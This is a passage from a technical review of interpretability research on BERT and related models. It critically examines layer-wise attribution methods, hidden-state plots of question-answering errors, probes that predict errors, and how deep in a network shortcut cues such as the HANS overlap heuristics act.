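Layer 7 did best, but the layer 0 scores did not go through the language-model head, so the improvement may come from the deeper layer, the decoding, or both. The comparison with integrated gradients involves two different classifiers. On AG News, where all the methods explained RoBERTa-base models, the best decoded layer scored 0.895 at revealing and 0.739 at hiding. Integrated gradients did slightly better at revealing (0.897) and clearly better at hiding (0.661, where lower is better). Hou and Castanon note that many of the competing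 methods measure how the prediction responds to altered inputs, which suits them to the hiding game.

The method assumes that the head, which was trained on layer 12 of the pre-trained model, can also decode layer 7 of a fine-tuned one. This requires that the directions that stood for particular words still do, which Hou and Castanon did not test directly. They argue that fine-tuning changes the weights very little, so the states remain in the same space. But any list of 768 numbers lies in the same 768-dimensional space, so this does not show that the directions still stand for the same words.

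Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on film reviews, sorted each layer's hidden states into 400 clusters, and counted the clusters in which more than 90% of the tokens came from sentences with the same label. There were 58 such clusters at layer 7, 141 at layer 8, 352 at layer 9 and 380 at layer 12. The upper layers' states seem to be organised more by label than by word, so a head that has to name words should work less well there.

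The best decoded layers for SST, 5 to 8, mostly lie below this change, so the assumption is plausible for them but doubtful for layers 9 to 12. The evidence is limited because Yu and colleagues used a different dataset, and the hidden states in a cluster with a single label may still differ from word to word. A direct test would apply the head to every layer of the fine-tuned model and count how often its top prediction is the word at that position.

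Even a head that passed this test would identify the word that a state resembles, not the words that contributed to it. If the state at "film" has absorbed information from "dull", the head may still identify it as "film" and give "dull" no credit. ALTI and DecompX instead trace the contributions of each word.

Hou and Castanon also listed the 50 most important tokens for each predicted label. For SST, the two lists shared no tokens with decoded Grad-CAM at layer 7, but with integrated gradients "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious" were on both. Hou and Castanon count such overlaps as noise, but an unfavourable word that matters in a review with a favourable label might also be a corrected cue. A method that leaves such words out could hide the cases most relevant to this report.

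### Matching states with training examples

The clusters are part of LACOAT, Yu and colleagues' own explanation method. A heatmap shows only how strongly a state affects the label, whereas LACOAT also shows what kind of state it is, by listing similar ones from the training data. It works in four steps:

1. For each layer, it clusters the states of words from the training texts, using up to 20 occurrences of each word, together with all the [CLS] states.
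2. For a new text, it uses integrated gradients to select the states that account for half of the total attribution at that layer.
3. A simple classifier assigns each selected state to a cluster, and the members of the cluster serve as the explanation.
4. ChatGPT summarises what the cluster has in common with the text.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with a negative film review and a fine-tuned RoBERTa. At layer 0, the most important word belonged to a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. At layer 6, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the most important state was [CLS], and its cluster contained the [CLS] states of similar sentences. Yu and colleagues describe this as an evolution from general language concepts to concepts that match the sentiment.

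Layer 0 consists of the embeddings, which contain no context, so its mixed cluster isn't a sign of confusion. The most important state is also selected separately at each layer, so the three clusters may not represent the same word. RoBERTa had 45 single-label clusters at layer 0 and 46 at layer 6, so the counts don't show a general move towards the label. They could miss some of the change, though, because negative words also occur in favourable reviews.

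Another of their examples looks more like a shortcut. BERT labelled a negative review containing the phrase "laughing stock" as positive. At layer 12, its cluster included both praise ("manages to charm") and criticism ("never quite lives up to its promise"). When Yu and colleagues replaced "laughing" with "kidding", BERT labelled the review correctly, so the final label depended on "laughing", possibly because BERT treated it as a sign of enjoyment. "Laughing" would count as a kept cue if it also favoured "positive" in an early readout, but they did not compute one.

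Four annotators evaluated explanations from the last layer for 50 texts. They found a relation between the text and the cluster in 48 cases, and the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44. It helped in 27 of the 28 cases where the prediction was correct and in 17 of the 22 where it was wrong. ChatGPT's summary helped in 17 of the 50 cases. The annotators' agreement on the questions about the clusters was only fair to moderate.

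In a separate comparison on 100 texts, the annotators rated LACOAT at least as useful as both integrated gradients and a third method in 89% of cases. That figure includes ties, and the annotators saw LACOAT's explanations for three layers but each other method's explanations for only one. Both evaluations measure plausibility.

To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues averaged the states in the most important cluster and subtracted the result from the last [CLS] state of RoBERTa. They then checked whether the label changed:

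| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels changed | Changed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| MultiNLI | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The paper's headline figure, up to 46% of predictions altered, is therefore the result for toxic comments. The effect on film reviews is less informative than it looks because 95% of the clusters at layer 12 have a single label. The average of a cluster therefore contains much of the information that the classification layer uses to choose that label, while a random vector of the same length contains almost none of it. Subtracting the average of a different cluster with the same label would be a better control because it would show whether the particular cluster matters. The test also provides no evidence about the clusters at layers 0 and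 6.

### Attention weights by layer

In *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, Stevens and Su (2020) took rationales from each layer's attention weights. They fine-tuned BERT-base to decide whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing. For each layer, they ranked the words by the total attention from [CLS] to each word across all heads. They compared these rankings with professional editors' changes, using 1,321 corrected spelling errors and 6,741 deletions of unnecessary text. If the first word that the editor changed was third in the ranking, for example, the rationale scored 1/3.

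Rationales from the early layers matched the editors better on spelling errors than on deletions. This makes sense because a model can often detect a misspelling from the word alone but needs context to identify an unnecessary phrase. At layer 11, the match worsened for both kinds of edit because [CLS] attended heavily to full stops. Information about the error may already have reached [CLS] through the layers below, so the heatmap alone doesn't show that BERT had lost it.

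At the last layer, attention weights matched the editors' changes better than gradients multiplied by the embeddings did. BERT was also about 12% more confident when the words it attended to most were those the editor had changed. These results concern plausibility. Attention weights don't measure a word's effect on the label, and Stevens and Su included sentences that BERT had wrongly classified as needing no edit.

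*Learning to Explain* (2026) goes further by training a small network to turn the attention patterns of an unchanged BERT-base into scores that match human rationales. Such a network may learn to highlight "dull" because people usually do, whether or not BERT relied on the word.

### Layer-wise SHAP

SHAP scores a word or phrase by the change in the output when it is added to the text, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. In the two-layer model, adding "not" to an empty text changes the final score by −1, and adding it to "bad" changes the score by +4. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 1.5. The SHAP value of "bad" is 0.5, and both values match those from integrated gradients.

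Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025), in *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, calculated SHAP values for the embeddings and encoder layers of a fine-tuned BERT, removing whole phrases by replacing them with padding tokens. One of their examples is an SST review that calls neither of two actors "a typical romantic lead" but praises their charm. The phrase "a fresh, quirky charm" counts against a positive label at the embedding level but in favour of one at the encoder level. The review's opening words, "neither parker", have a positive value at both levels, so the negation isn't the misleading part.

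This looks like an early mistake that later layers correct. Thogesan and colleagues attribute it to the embedding layer associating the phrase with criticism in context. But BERT's embeddings contain no context beyond a word's position, and the paper doesn't define a separate readout for them. If both maps measured the final output after the same replacements, they should be identical. If the embedding map describes some earlier output, its meaning depends on how the researchers obtained that output.

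Padding tokens in the middle of a sentence are a further complication, because BERT's inputs normally contain them only at the end, where the attention mask excludes them.

In Thogesan and colleagues' second example, "Read the book, forget the movie!", the phrase "forget the movie" is negative in the embedding map but strongly positive in the encoder map, although it is plainly criticism. They compared their maps only with SHAP applied to BERT as a whole and did not include human evaluation. The examples therefore aren't good evidence that later layers corrected anything.

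### Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, combine state scores with attention. At every layer b, their method calculates integrated gradients for each position and rescales them to a vector R. It also calculates ∇A, the gradient of the label's score with respect to each attention weight. In the version they tested, it multiplies the two, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix, which stands for the part of each state that bypasses attention:

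$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big) + \mathbb{1}$$

It rescales the rows, then multiplies the matrices of all layers to get a single map. Positive entries are meant to show support for the label, and negative entries are meant to show opposition.

This adds information about how words interact, but the signs are hard to interpret. An attention weight with a negative gradient and a word with a negative score produce a positive entry when multiplied, so a word that opposes the label could appear to support it. The same can happen when the method multiplies the matrices of different layers. The final map also loses the completeness of integrated gradients, since its entries no longer add up to the change in the output.

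Mersha and Kalita tracked the scores for one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing", through the layers of a BERT-base model trained on IMDB. The scores were low in layers 1 to 4, rose to a peak at layer 8, dipped at layer 10 and were highest at layer 12. Across these layers, the scores shifted from words such as "was" to "absolutely" and "amazing". The sentence contains no misleading cue, so it can't show how the method would display one.

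On film reviews, the combined map matched human rationales better than the other methods did, whether the researchers selected 5% or 50% of the tokens. They used deletion and insertion tests only on images, where their method also did best. The published evidence for text is therefore about plausibility, although Mersha and Kalita describe the explanations as more faithful. With 50 points on the path and 12 layers, the method needs about 600 gradient calculations per text, compared with 50 for ordinary integrated gradients.

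### Why an early map can look wrong

As the "not bad" example showed, a state score also reflects how later layers process the state. So a high score for "terrible" at layer 2 in a favourable review does not necessarily mean that layer 2 favoured the wrong label.

The choice of baseline can also create patterns in the scores. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, applied integrated gradients within single layers of BERT-base to measure how much each state contributes to the next layer's states instead of the final label. The baseline for the attention part strongly affected how well the scores for the parts of a layer agreed with the scores for the whole layer. Agreement was best when they used the receiving token's own state as the baseline for every position. This choice makes a token's contribution to its own next state zero by definition, so they had to estimate that contribution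 separately. Without this correction, a map would show "not" contributing nothing to its own next state, regardless of what BERT computes.

A map of one layer may also miss information that appears only in combination with other layers. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which explains text classifiers by comparing their activations, scored 1.52 times as high on one deletion measure with all layers as with only the second-to-last layer. Most of the gain came from the first three layers it combined.

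A researcher can easily check for some of these effects by recomputing the layer 2 map with a different baseline or by replacing the deleted words with other neutral material. If "not" still stands out, the highlight is less likely to be an artefact of those choices.

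## Wrong answers that show in early layers of question-answering models

Some of the strongest claims about early mistakes come from studies of models that answer questions about a passage. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), van Aken, Winter and colleagues plotted BERT's hidden states at each layer and concluded that prediction errors are recognisable even in early layers. Their evidence is a few plots, which they interpreted after they knew which answers were wrong. Researchers have since predicted errors on held-out questions with some success, mostly in GPT-style models, but the errors are usually easier to predict from the middle and upper layers than from the early ones.

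### Plotting the hidden states

Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and on bAbI, a set of artificial reasoning tasks. They fine-tuned BERT-large on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several parts of a text. They randomly picked test questions, some answered correctly and some incorrectly, and collected the hidden states of all tokens at every layer.

To plot these states, they used principal component analysis (PCA). For the tokens of one text at one layer, PCA finds the direction v₁ along which the states vary most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to it along which they vary most. A token with state $h_i$ gets the coordinates

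$$(x_i,\ y_i) = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v_1,\ (h_i-\bar h)\cdot v_2\big)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average state. Tokens with similar coordinates appear as a cluster.

The plots suggested four phases, which the paper illustrates with the SQuAD question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" At layer 2, words about schools formed one cluster and words about countries another. In the middle layers, "detention" clustered with "schools" and the countries that use this punishment. In higher layers, the question's tokens moved close to the sentence that contains the answer, which the paper calls the supporting fact. In the last layer, the answer "detention" was separate from all other tokens.

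Probes on each layer gave a similar order. BERT's ability to classify names developed first, and its ability to link mentions of the same thing peaked later. A probe for identifying supporting facts did best in the upper layers. But the paper doesn't report probe results separately for right and wrong answers, so its account of errors is based on the plots.

The HotpotQA results come closest to linking matching and errors numerically. The supporting-fact probe never became very accurate on this dataset, and BERT scored 80.4 when the passage contained only supporting facts but 56.8 when it included distracting sentences.

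### Two kinds of wrong answer

When BERT was fairly confident of a wrong answer, the phases looked similar to those for a right answer but centred on the wrong words. In the paper's SQuAD example, where BERT wrongly answered "lectures", the plot shows the question's tokens close to the sentence containing that word, while the true supporting fact doesn't stand out from the rest of the passage. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that BERT matched the question with the wrong fact and then extracted an answer from it. On this account, the mistake came from an earlier layer, and the last step worked normally.

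*VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020), an interactive tool for making such plots, places the matching of questions and facts in the third quarter of the layers, roughly layers 7 to 9 of 12. The sign of a wrong answer is therefore early only in the sense that it appears before the output, and it comes well after the first layers. According to the paper, a wrong match is often the problem when the wrong answer is of the same type as the right one, such as one date instead of another.

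In the other kind of error, the tokens do not progress through the phases. They stay in one large cloud, or the topical clusters of the first layers remain through the last layer. This often happens when BERT gives its answer a low probability, and the answer may not even be of the right type. The plot may then add little to what the probability already shows.

"Lectures" could be a case where later layers kept an early shortcut cue. If its sentence shares words with the question, BERT may have relied on this overlap, which often points to the right sentence in SQuAD. But a plot of distances doesn't show which answer the early layers favoured.

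### Reading distances from a plot

PCA can make two states look closer than they are, but never further apart. For example, the points (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) coincide if the plot leaves out the third dimension, and a plot of BERT's states leaves out 766 dimensions. A gap in the plot is therefore good evidence that two groups of states differ. The claim that BERT matched the question with the "lectures" sentence depends instead on closeness, which is weak evidence that states are alike.

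Van Aken and colleagues partly addressed this problem by running a clustering algorithm on the full hidden states. The resulting clusters corresponded to those in the plots, but the researchers had chosen the number of clusters to fit the plots, and they don't report a figure for how closely the two matched. VisBERT also fits PCA separately for each text and layer, so a token's position can change from one plot to the next just because the axes have changed.

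The directions of greatest variation may also have little to do with the answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, makes this point about its own PCA plots and uses probes for more targeted tests.

Another weakness is the small number of examples. The 2019 paper doesn't count how many wrong answers and how many right answers followed a wrong match. *Subjective Question Answering* (2020), which uses the same approach, also plots a single randomly chosen text for each outcome.

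A model can answer correctly even when it fails to match the question to the supporting fact. Albilali, Al-Twairesh and Hosny (2021), in *What does BERT learn from Arabic machine reading comprehension datasets?*, made similar plots for AraBERT, an Arabic model with BERT-base's architecture. One question asked when the footballer Kevin De Bruyne joined Manchester City. AraBERT correctly answered 2015, although the question's tokens were far from the supporting fact at layer 7. When the researchers added a jumble of words from the question and another sentence of the passage, the question's tokens moved close to the jumble and AraBERT answered 2012.

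Albilali and colleagues attribute the error to the model's failure to find the supporting fact at layer 7. But the same failure appears in the plot for the right answer, so it can't be enough to cause an error. The question is also unsurprisingly close to the jumble, since they share words. The accuracy figures are better evidence that AraBERT relies on matching keywords. On one dataset, such additions reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 68.9% to 48.5%, although people could still easily find the answer.

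Similar caution is needed with GPT-style models. Van Aken and colleagues plotted GPT-2's last layer for the bAbI question "What is Emily afraid of?", where the passage says that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats. An irrelevant sentence, "Sheep are afraid of wolves", stood out along with the relevant one. The answer, "cats", did not stand out clearly, even though the model scored 99.9 on bAbI.

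### Competing numbers in the later layers

Ramnath and colleagues measured importance instead of distance. From their layer-wise integrated gradients, they took the five passage words with the highest scores at each layer. The layers differed mainly in these top words, while the scores of the remaining words were almost uniform. On SQuAD, the top five changed with depth as follows:

| Share of the five highest-scoring words | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 |
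|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | 27.0% | 30.8% | 34.6% |
| Words that also occur in the question | 22.9% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| Words within five places of the answer | 9.5% | 11.6% | 13.7% |

This looks like a gradual move from the question to the answer. Ramnath and colleagues then examined "how many" and "how much" questions, where a passage may contain several plausible numbers. At each layer, they divided the count of numbers among the top five words by the count in the whole passage. They interpret this ratio as the share of confusing words that the layer treats as important. Their second dataset, DuoRC, has longer passages.

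| | SQuAD | DuoRC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about quantities | 799 | 310 |
| Ratio at layer 0 | 5.6% | 12.9% |
| Ratio at layer 10 | 17.7% | 21.6% |
| Ratio at layer 11 | 15.5% | 22.6% |
| Exactly correct answers | 87.35% | 53.5% |

The ratio therefore grew with depth, although BERT answered most of the SQuAD questions correctly. BERT was also more confident on SQuAD quantity questions whose passages contained several numbers (86.5%) than on other kinds of questions (80.4%). In one example, it correctly answered that the Broncos had made eight Super Bowl appearances, although "four" and "second" also scored highly in the later layers.

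The ratio may overstate the role of confusing words, because the count of numbers seems to include the right answer. If a passage contains six numbers and only the right one is among the top five words, the ratio is 1/6, or 16.7%. Some of the ratio's growth could therefore come from the answer, whose words also gain importance in later layers. The example with "four" and "second" shows that other numbers can score highly too, but not how often.

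A high score doesn't mean that a number misleads BERT, either, because the scores have no direction. The final step of the model even gives rival answers some importance automatically. BERT gives each position i a score $s_i$ as the possible start of the answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_{\text{eight}}}{\partial s_{\text{four}}} = -\,p_{\text{eight}}\,p_{\text{four}}$$

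In the second formula, a small rise in the score of "four" lowers the probability of "eight" in proportion to the probability of "four". If that probability is 0.1, "four" has a thousand times as much effect as a word with a probability of 0.0001. A wrong answer with a fairly high probability can therefore get a high attribution even when BERT correctly ranks it second.

The plots by Ramnath and colleagues fit this explanation. The hidden states of "eight" and "four" stayed close together through all twelve layers, and the researchers couldn't identify the layer where BERT distinguished them. The final scores depend on only one direction of the hidden state for the start of the answer and one for its end, so two very similar states can still get different scores.

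### Do later layers clear away distractors?

The results for numbers suggest that later layers do not remove every distractor from the hidden states. BERT may keep several candidate answers and select one near the output. The VisBERT paper also reports that other possible answers sometimes stand apart in the last layers, which is consistent with DiffMask's late removal of a plausible wrong answer on SQuAD.

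Interventions on GPT-style models provide causal evidence that a distractor can affect the output even when some parts of the model give it little weight. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant sentences before prompts with a known answer. For example, adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1 points. The middle-layer attention heads that select for the relevant kind of answer gave such sentences little weight, but the correct answer's score still fell.

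To find the source of the drop, they replaced the outputs of the middle layers' attention heads at the last position with those from a run without the irrelevant text. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost score, depending on the model and the length of the text. Preventing the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text raised the score by at most 0.17 points. The irrelevant text must therefore have affected these heads mostly indirectly, for example through hidden states that already contained some of its content.

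Kukreja and colleagues also identified about ten heads per model that attended to the irrelevant text while contributing less to the right answer. Blocking these heads from attending to that text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. Parts of these models therefore carry a distractor's influence towards the output. The experiments don't show whether BERT does the same with competing numbers in a passage.

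### Predicting errors on new questions

To claim that early layers predict errors, a researcher would have to choose the layer and the warning sign in advance, apply them to new questions without knowing the answers, and report the false alarms. Suppose a model gets 120 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a mismatch between question and fact appears in 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Using the mismatch as the warning sign would flag 96 wrong answers and 176 right ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged answers would be right. The sign should also improve predictions that already use simpler measures, such as the model's confidence or the length of the answer.

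Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, came closest to such a test for encoders. They measured how similar the hidden states of an answer's tokens were in DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT. On SQuAD's test questions, the similarity was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones only at layers 5 and 6. On SubjQA, which has questions about reviews, this difference began at layer 4.

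They then trained a small network to predict from the similarities at all six layers whether an answer was right. The table shows its macro F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight:

| | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from similarities alone | 63.6% | 69.4% |
| Simple features | 87.2% | 61.9% |
| Best combination | 88.4% | 76.4% |

The simple features were mainly the answer's length and its word overlap with the question, plus one similarity score from the last layer. Hidden states thus added little on SQuAD but considerably more on SubjQA. Neither result comes from predicting with early layers alone. The paper's plot also uses the tokens of the true answer, and if the network's inputs do too, the method can't check an answer without already having the correct one.

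Recent tests on GPT-style models usually report AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, with guessing scoring 0.5. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) comes closest to testing early error prediction. Its prompts included questions derived from SQuAD and had missing, replaced or misspelled words, or irrelevant sentences. A probe on the hidden state after the first layer predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught 2.6 times as many failures as flagging prompts at random.

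This shows that information available after one layer can predict an error, but not that the first layer has already made it. The probe may detect that a question is hard or that the damage affected an important word. When Garg and Beck patched clean hidden states into the damaged runs, the damaged positions mattered most in the early layers and the undamaged ones in later layers. Much of the processing that determines whether the model recovers may therefore happen after the first layer.

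For undamaged questions, early layers seem less informative. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token of trivia questions, before the model began to answer. Probes on early layers generally did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. The probes also worked on other factual datasets but not on mathematical word problems. On new trivia questions, a classifier that used only the text of the question did slightly better than the probes.

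In mathematics and code, too, hidden states do not always predict correctness better than the text does. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted one model's success on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the problem's words. For another model's success on programming tasks, the word-based classifier did slightly better (0.83 against 0.81). In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), surface features of the text predicted correctness across questions about as well as hidden states did.

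*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) makes the strictest comparison. It first combined the answer, the prompt, the model's confidence and its consistency across repeated answers into one predictor, then added hidden states from about 70% of the way through the model. The hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 for recalling the codes of security weaknesses and attack techniques, and by 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement because, in one model, the code alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98.

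A probe that reliably predicts errors may not reveal their cause. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.95 in one GPT-style model. The signal was generally strongest 70% to 85% of the way through the layers. Removing the probe's direction changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. Patching in hidden states from correct solutions often made the output incoherent, so that test provides little evidence about whether the original states caused the error.

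Extractive question answering is easier to test this way because a researcher can change one sentence of the passage without changing the question. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) used causal interventions to identify the parts of GPT-style models that take an answer from the passage. For BERT's "lectures" error, a researcher could replace the wrongly matched sentence with a neutral one of the same length, save the question's hidden states at layer 7, and patch them into the original run. If this corrected the answer, the original states at layer 7 would have been necessary for the error.

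## Predictions and shortcuts read from intermediate layers

Shortcuts act at different depths in different models. In image classifiers, a simple shortcut can settle the prediction within the first few layers. In BERT models trained on natural language inference, signs of a more complex shortcut appear only near the output. In some GPT-style models, late layers turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The studies used different cues and measurements, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

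### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth, the first layer from which a simple classifier on the hidden states always agrees with the network's final output. Their classifier is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN). To label an input at layer ℓ, it finds the 30 training examples with the most similar hidden states at that layer and takes the most common label among them. If $\hat y_\ell(x)$ is this label and $\hat y(x)$ is the network's final prediction, then

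$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\ell : \hat y_j(x) = \hat y(x)\ \text{for every layer } j \ge \ell\}$$

Layer 0 is the input. Suppose a six-layer network labels a review favourable, and k-NN labels it unfavourable at layers 0, 2 and 3 and favourable at layers 1, 4, 5 and 6. The prediction depth is 4 rather than 1 because k-NN disagrees with the network at layers 2 and 3.

The definition uses the network's own prediction instead of the correct label, so wrong predictions have a depth too. Depth increases when a cue changes the early label and later layers correct it, and may decrease when they keep the cue. In the two-layer examples, which use the sum of word scores in place of k-NN, "not bad" has a depth of 2 because its label changes at the second layer. The misclassified "could not look away" has a depth of 1.

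Baldock and colleagues tested three kinds of image classifier on four datasets. Predictions with a low depth were more likely to be correct, and networks trained on different parts of the data were more likely to agree on them. But for some low-depth images, most of the 250 networks gave the same wrong label. A shortcut that all the networks had learned would produce this pattern, although mislabelled images would too.

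Prediction depth needs some adaptation for BERT. At layer 0, the [CLS] state is the same for every text, so k-NN can't use it to tell reviews apart. A researcher would have to average the states of all the tokens, at least at that layer. k-NN also compares whole hidden states, including dimensions that don't affect the label, so its predictions may match the model's output at a later layer than a trained head's would.

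### Easy shortcuts in image classifiers

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to study when shortcuts do harm. They argue that a network relies on a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the features that justify the label. To test this, they joined pairs of images, one above the other, and trained a ResNet-18 to sort the pairs into two classes. Both images predicted the class perfectly, but Murali and colleagues treated the top one as the shortcut and blanked it out in the test. The table gives the mean prediction depth of each kind of image when classified separately:

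| Top image (shortcut) | Bottom image | Accuracy with the top blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

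When the top image had the higher depth, the network learned to use the bottom one. When the top image was clearly easier, accuracy without it fell to about chance. In the last row, where the two depths are close, the result varied widely between training runs (standard deviation of 20 points).

In a second experiment, Murali and colleagues added a white patch to images of ten Japanese characters, in a different position for each character. A VGG16 network trained on these images had a mean prediction depth of 1.06, compared with 5.25 for one trained without the patches. On images without patches, the first network recognised only about 8% of characters, while the second recognised about 98%.

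They found a similar but weaker pattern with a real shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray is a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis. For a 121-layer DenseNet, the mean prediction depth was 53 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75 when none did. Its AUROC was 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without. Patients with a drain may also have had more obvious disease, which could explain some of this difference.

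Low depth alone doesn't reveal a shortcut, because ordinary digits also have low depth. Murali and colleagues therefore treat a cluster of early predictions as a warning only when the task should be hard, then use heatmaps to see what the early layers respond to. In their examples, the cluster appeared within the first two passes through the training data. Their experiments all used images and don't show that a word such as "not" would settle a BERT classifier's prediction equally early.

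Even a white patch can affect predictions mainly in the later layers. Kaya and colleagues studied a VGG-16 that an attacker had trained to label any image with a small white square as a dog. Without the square, the network was right 92% of the time. On images with the square, the fourth of six inner classifiers was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the final output 12%.

The difference probably comes from training. The network in Murali and colleagues' experiment could label every training image from the patch, so it had little need to learn the characters. The attacked network also had to classify ordinary images, so it still computed evidence that the square had to override. The square may also have had an effect in earlier layers that the inner classifiers missed. If Kaya and colleagues trained these classifiers only on clean images, nothing in that training would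 have taught them to respond to the square.

### Syntactic heuristics in BERT

The most detailed evidence on the depth of a shortcut in an encoder comes from natural language inference. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, studied three rules that models learn from MultiNLI. Each predicts "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats material from the premise:

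- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any sentence made from its words. This fails for "The pupil was asked by the teacher" and "The pupil asked the teacher".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. If nurses working with the doctors refused, this rule wrongly concludes that "the doctors refused".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete clause inside it. From a sentence that begins "If the accountants knew", this rule wrongly concludes that they did know.

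The HANS test set contains sentence pairs designed to expose these rules. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned BERT-large on 25 to 16,000 MultiNLI pairs, using only entailments and contradictions. They then turned each test pair into two statements, one answering "yes" to whether the hypothesis follows and one answering "no", and ran two probes on the [CLS] states.

The first probe is logistic regression, trained on the correct labels. The second, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses no labels. It searches for a linear projection of the hidden states that gives the two statements opposite truth values, since one must be true and the other false. Logistic regression can use any information that helps predict the label, but CCS works only if the states separate true statements from false ones fairly clearly.

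If BERT relies on the three rules, its hidden states should become more useful for MultiNLI than for HANS. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux therefore use the difference between the logistic regression scores on the two datasets as a measure of the shortcut. The results at layer 23 of 24 were as follows, with 0.5 as the level of guessing:

| Fine-tuning examples | MultiNLI, logistic regression | HANS, logistic regression | MultiNLI, CCS | HANS, CCS |
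|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | just above 0.5 | just above 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 8,000, plus 8,000 from HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT showed no sign of the shortcut. Its scores were so low that a shortcut could have gone unnoticed, but DeBERTa, a newer encoder with higher scores, also did slightly better on HANS (0.70) than on MultiNLI (0.68). A clear difference between the two datasets appeared in BERT with 8,000 training examples and disappeared when the training data included HANS pairs.

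The shortcut also seems to grow with the amount of training data, but this depends on the layer. Between 8,000 and 16,000 examples, the difference between the two scores barely changed at layer 23 but grew considerably at layer 21:

| Layer | MultiNLI score (16,000 examples) | HANS score (16,000 examples) | Difference (16,000) | Difference (8,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
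| 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 19 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 22 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 23 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The difference is largest near the output but not at the last layer. It first appears where the MultiNLI score starts to rise steeply. In the lower layers, the probe could hardly predict either label, so this measure would have missed a shortcut there. The late start may mark the layer at which the probe can first read BERT's answer, even if overlap between the sentences influences earlier layers.

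The measure is also indirect. A low HANS score means the correct answer is hard to extract from the hidden states, not that BERT predicts "entailment" because of repeated words. A more direct test would train a readout on MultiNLI at each layer and count how often it wrongly predicts "entailment" for HANS pairs.

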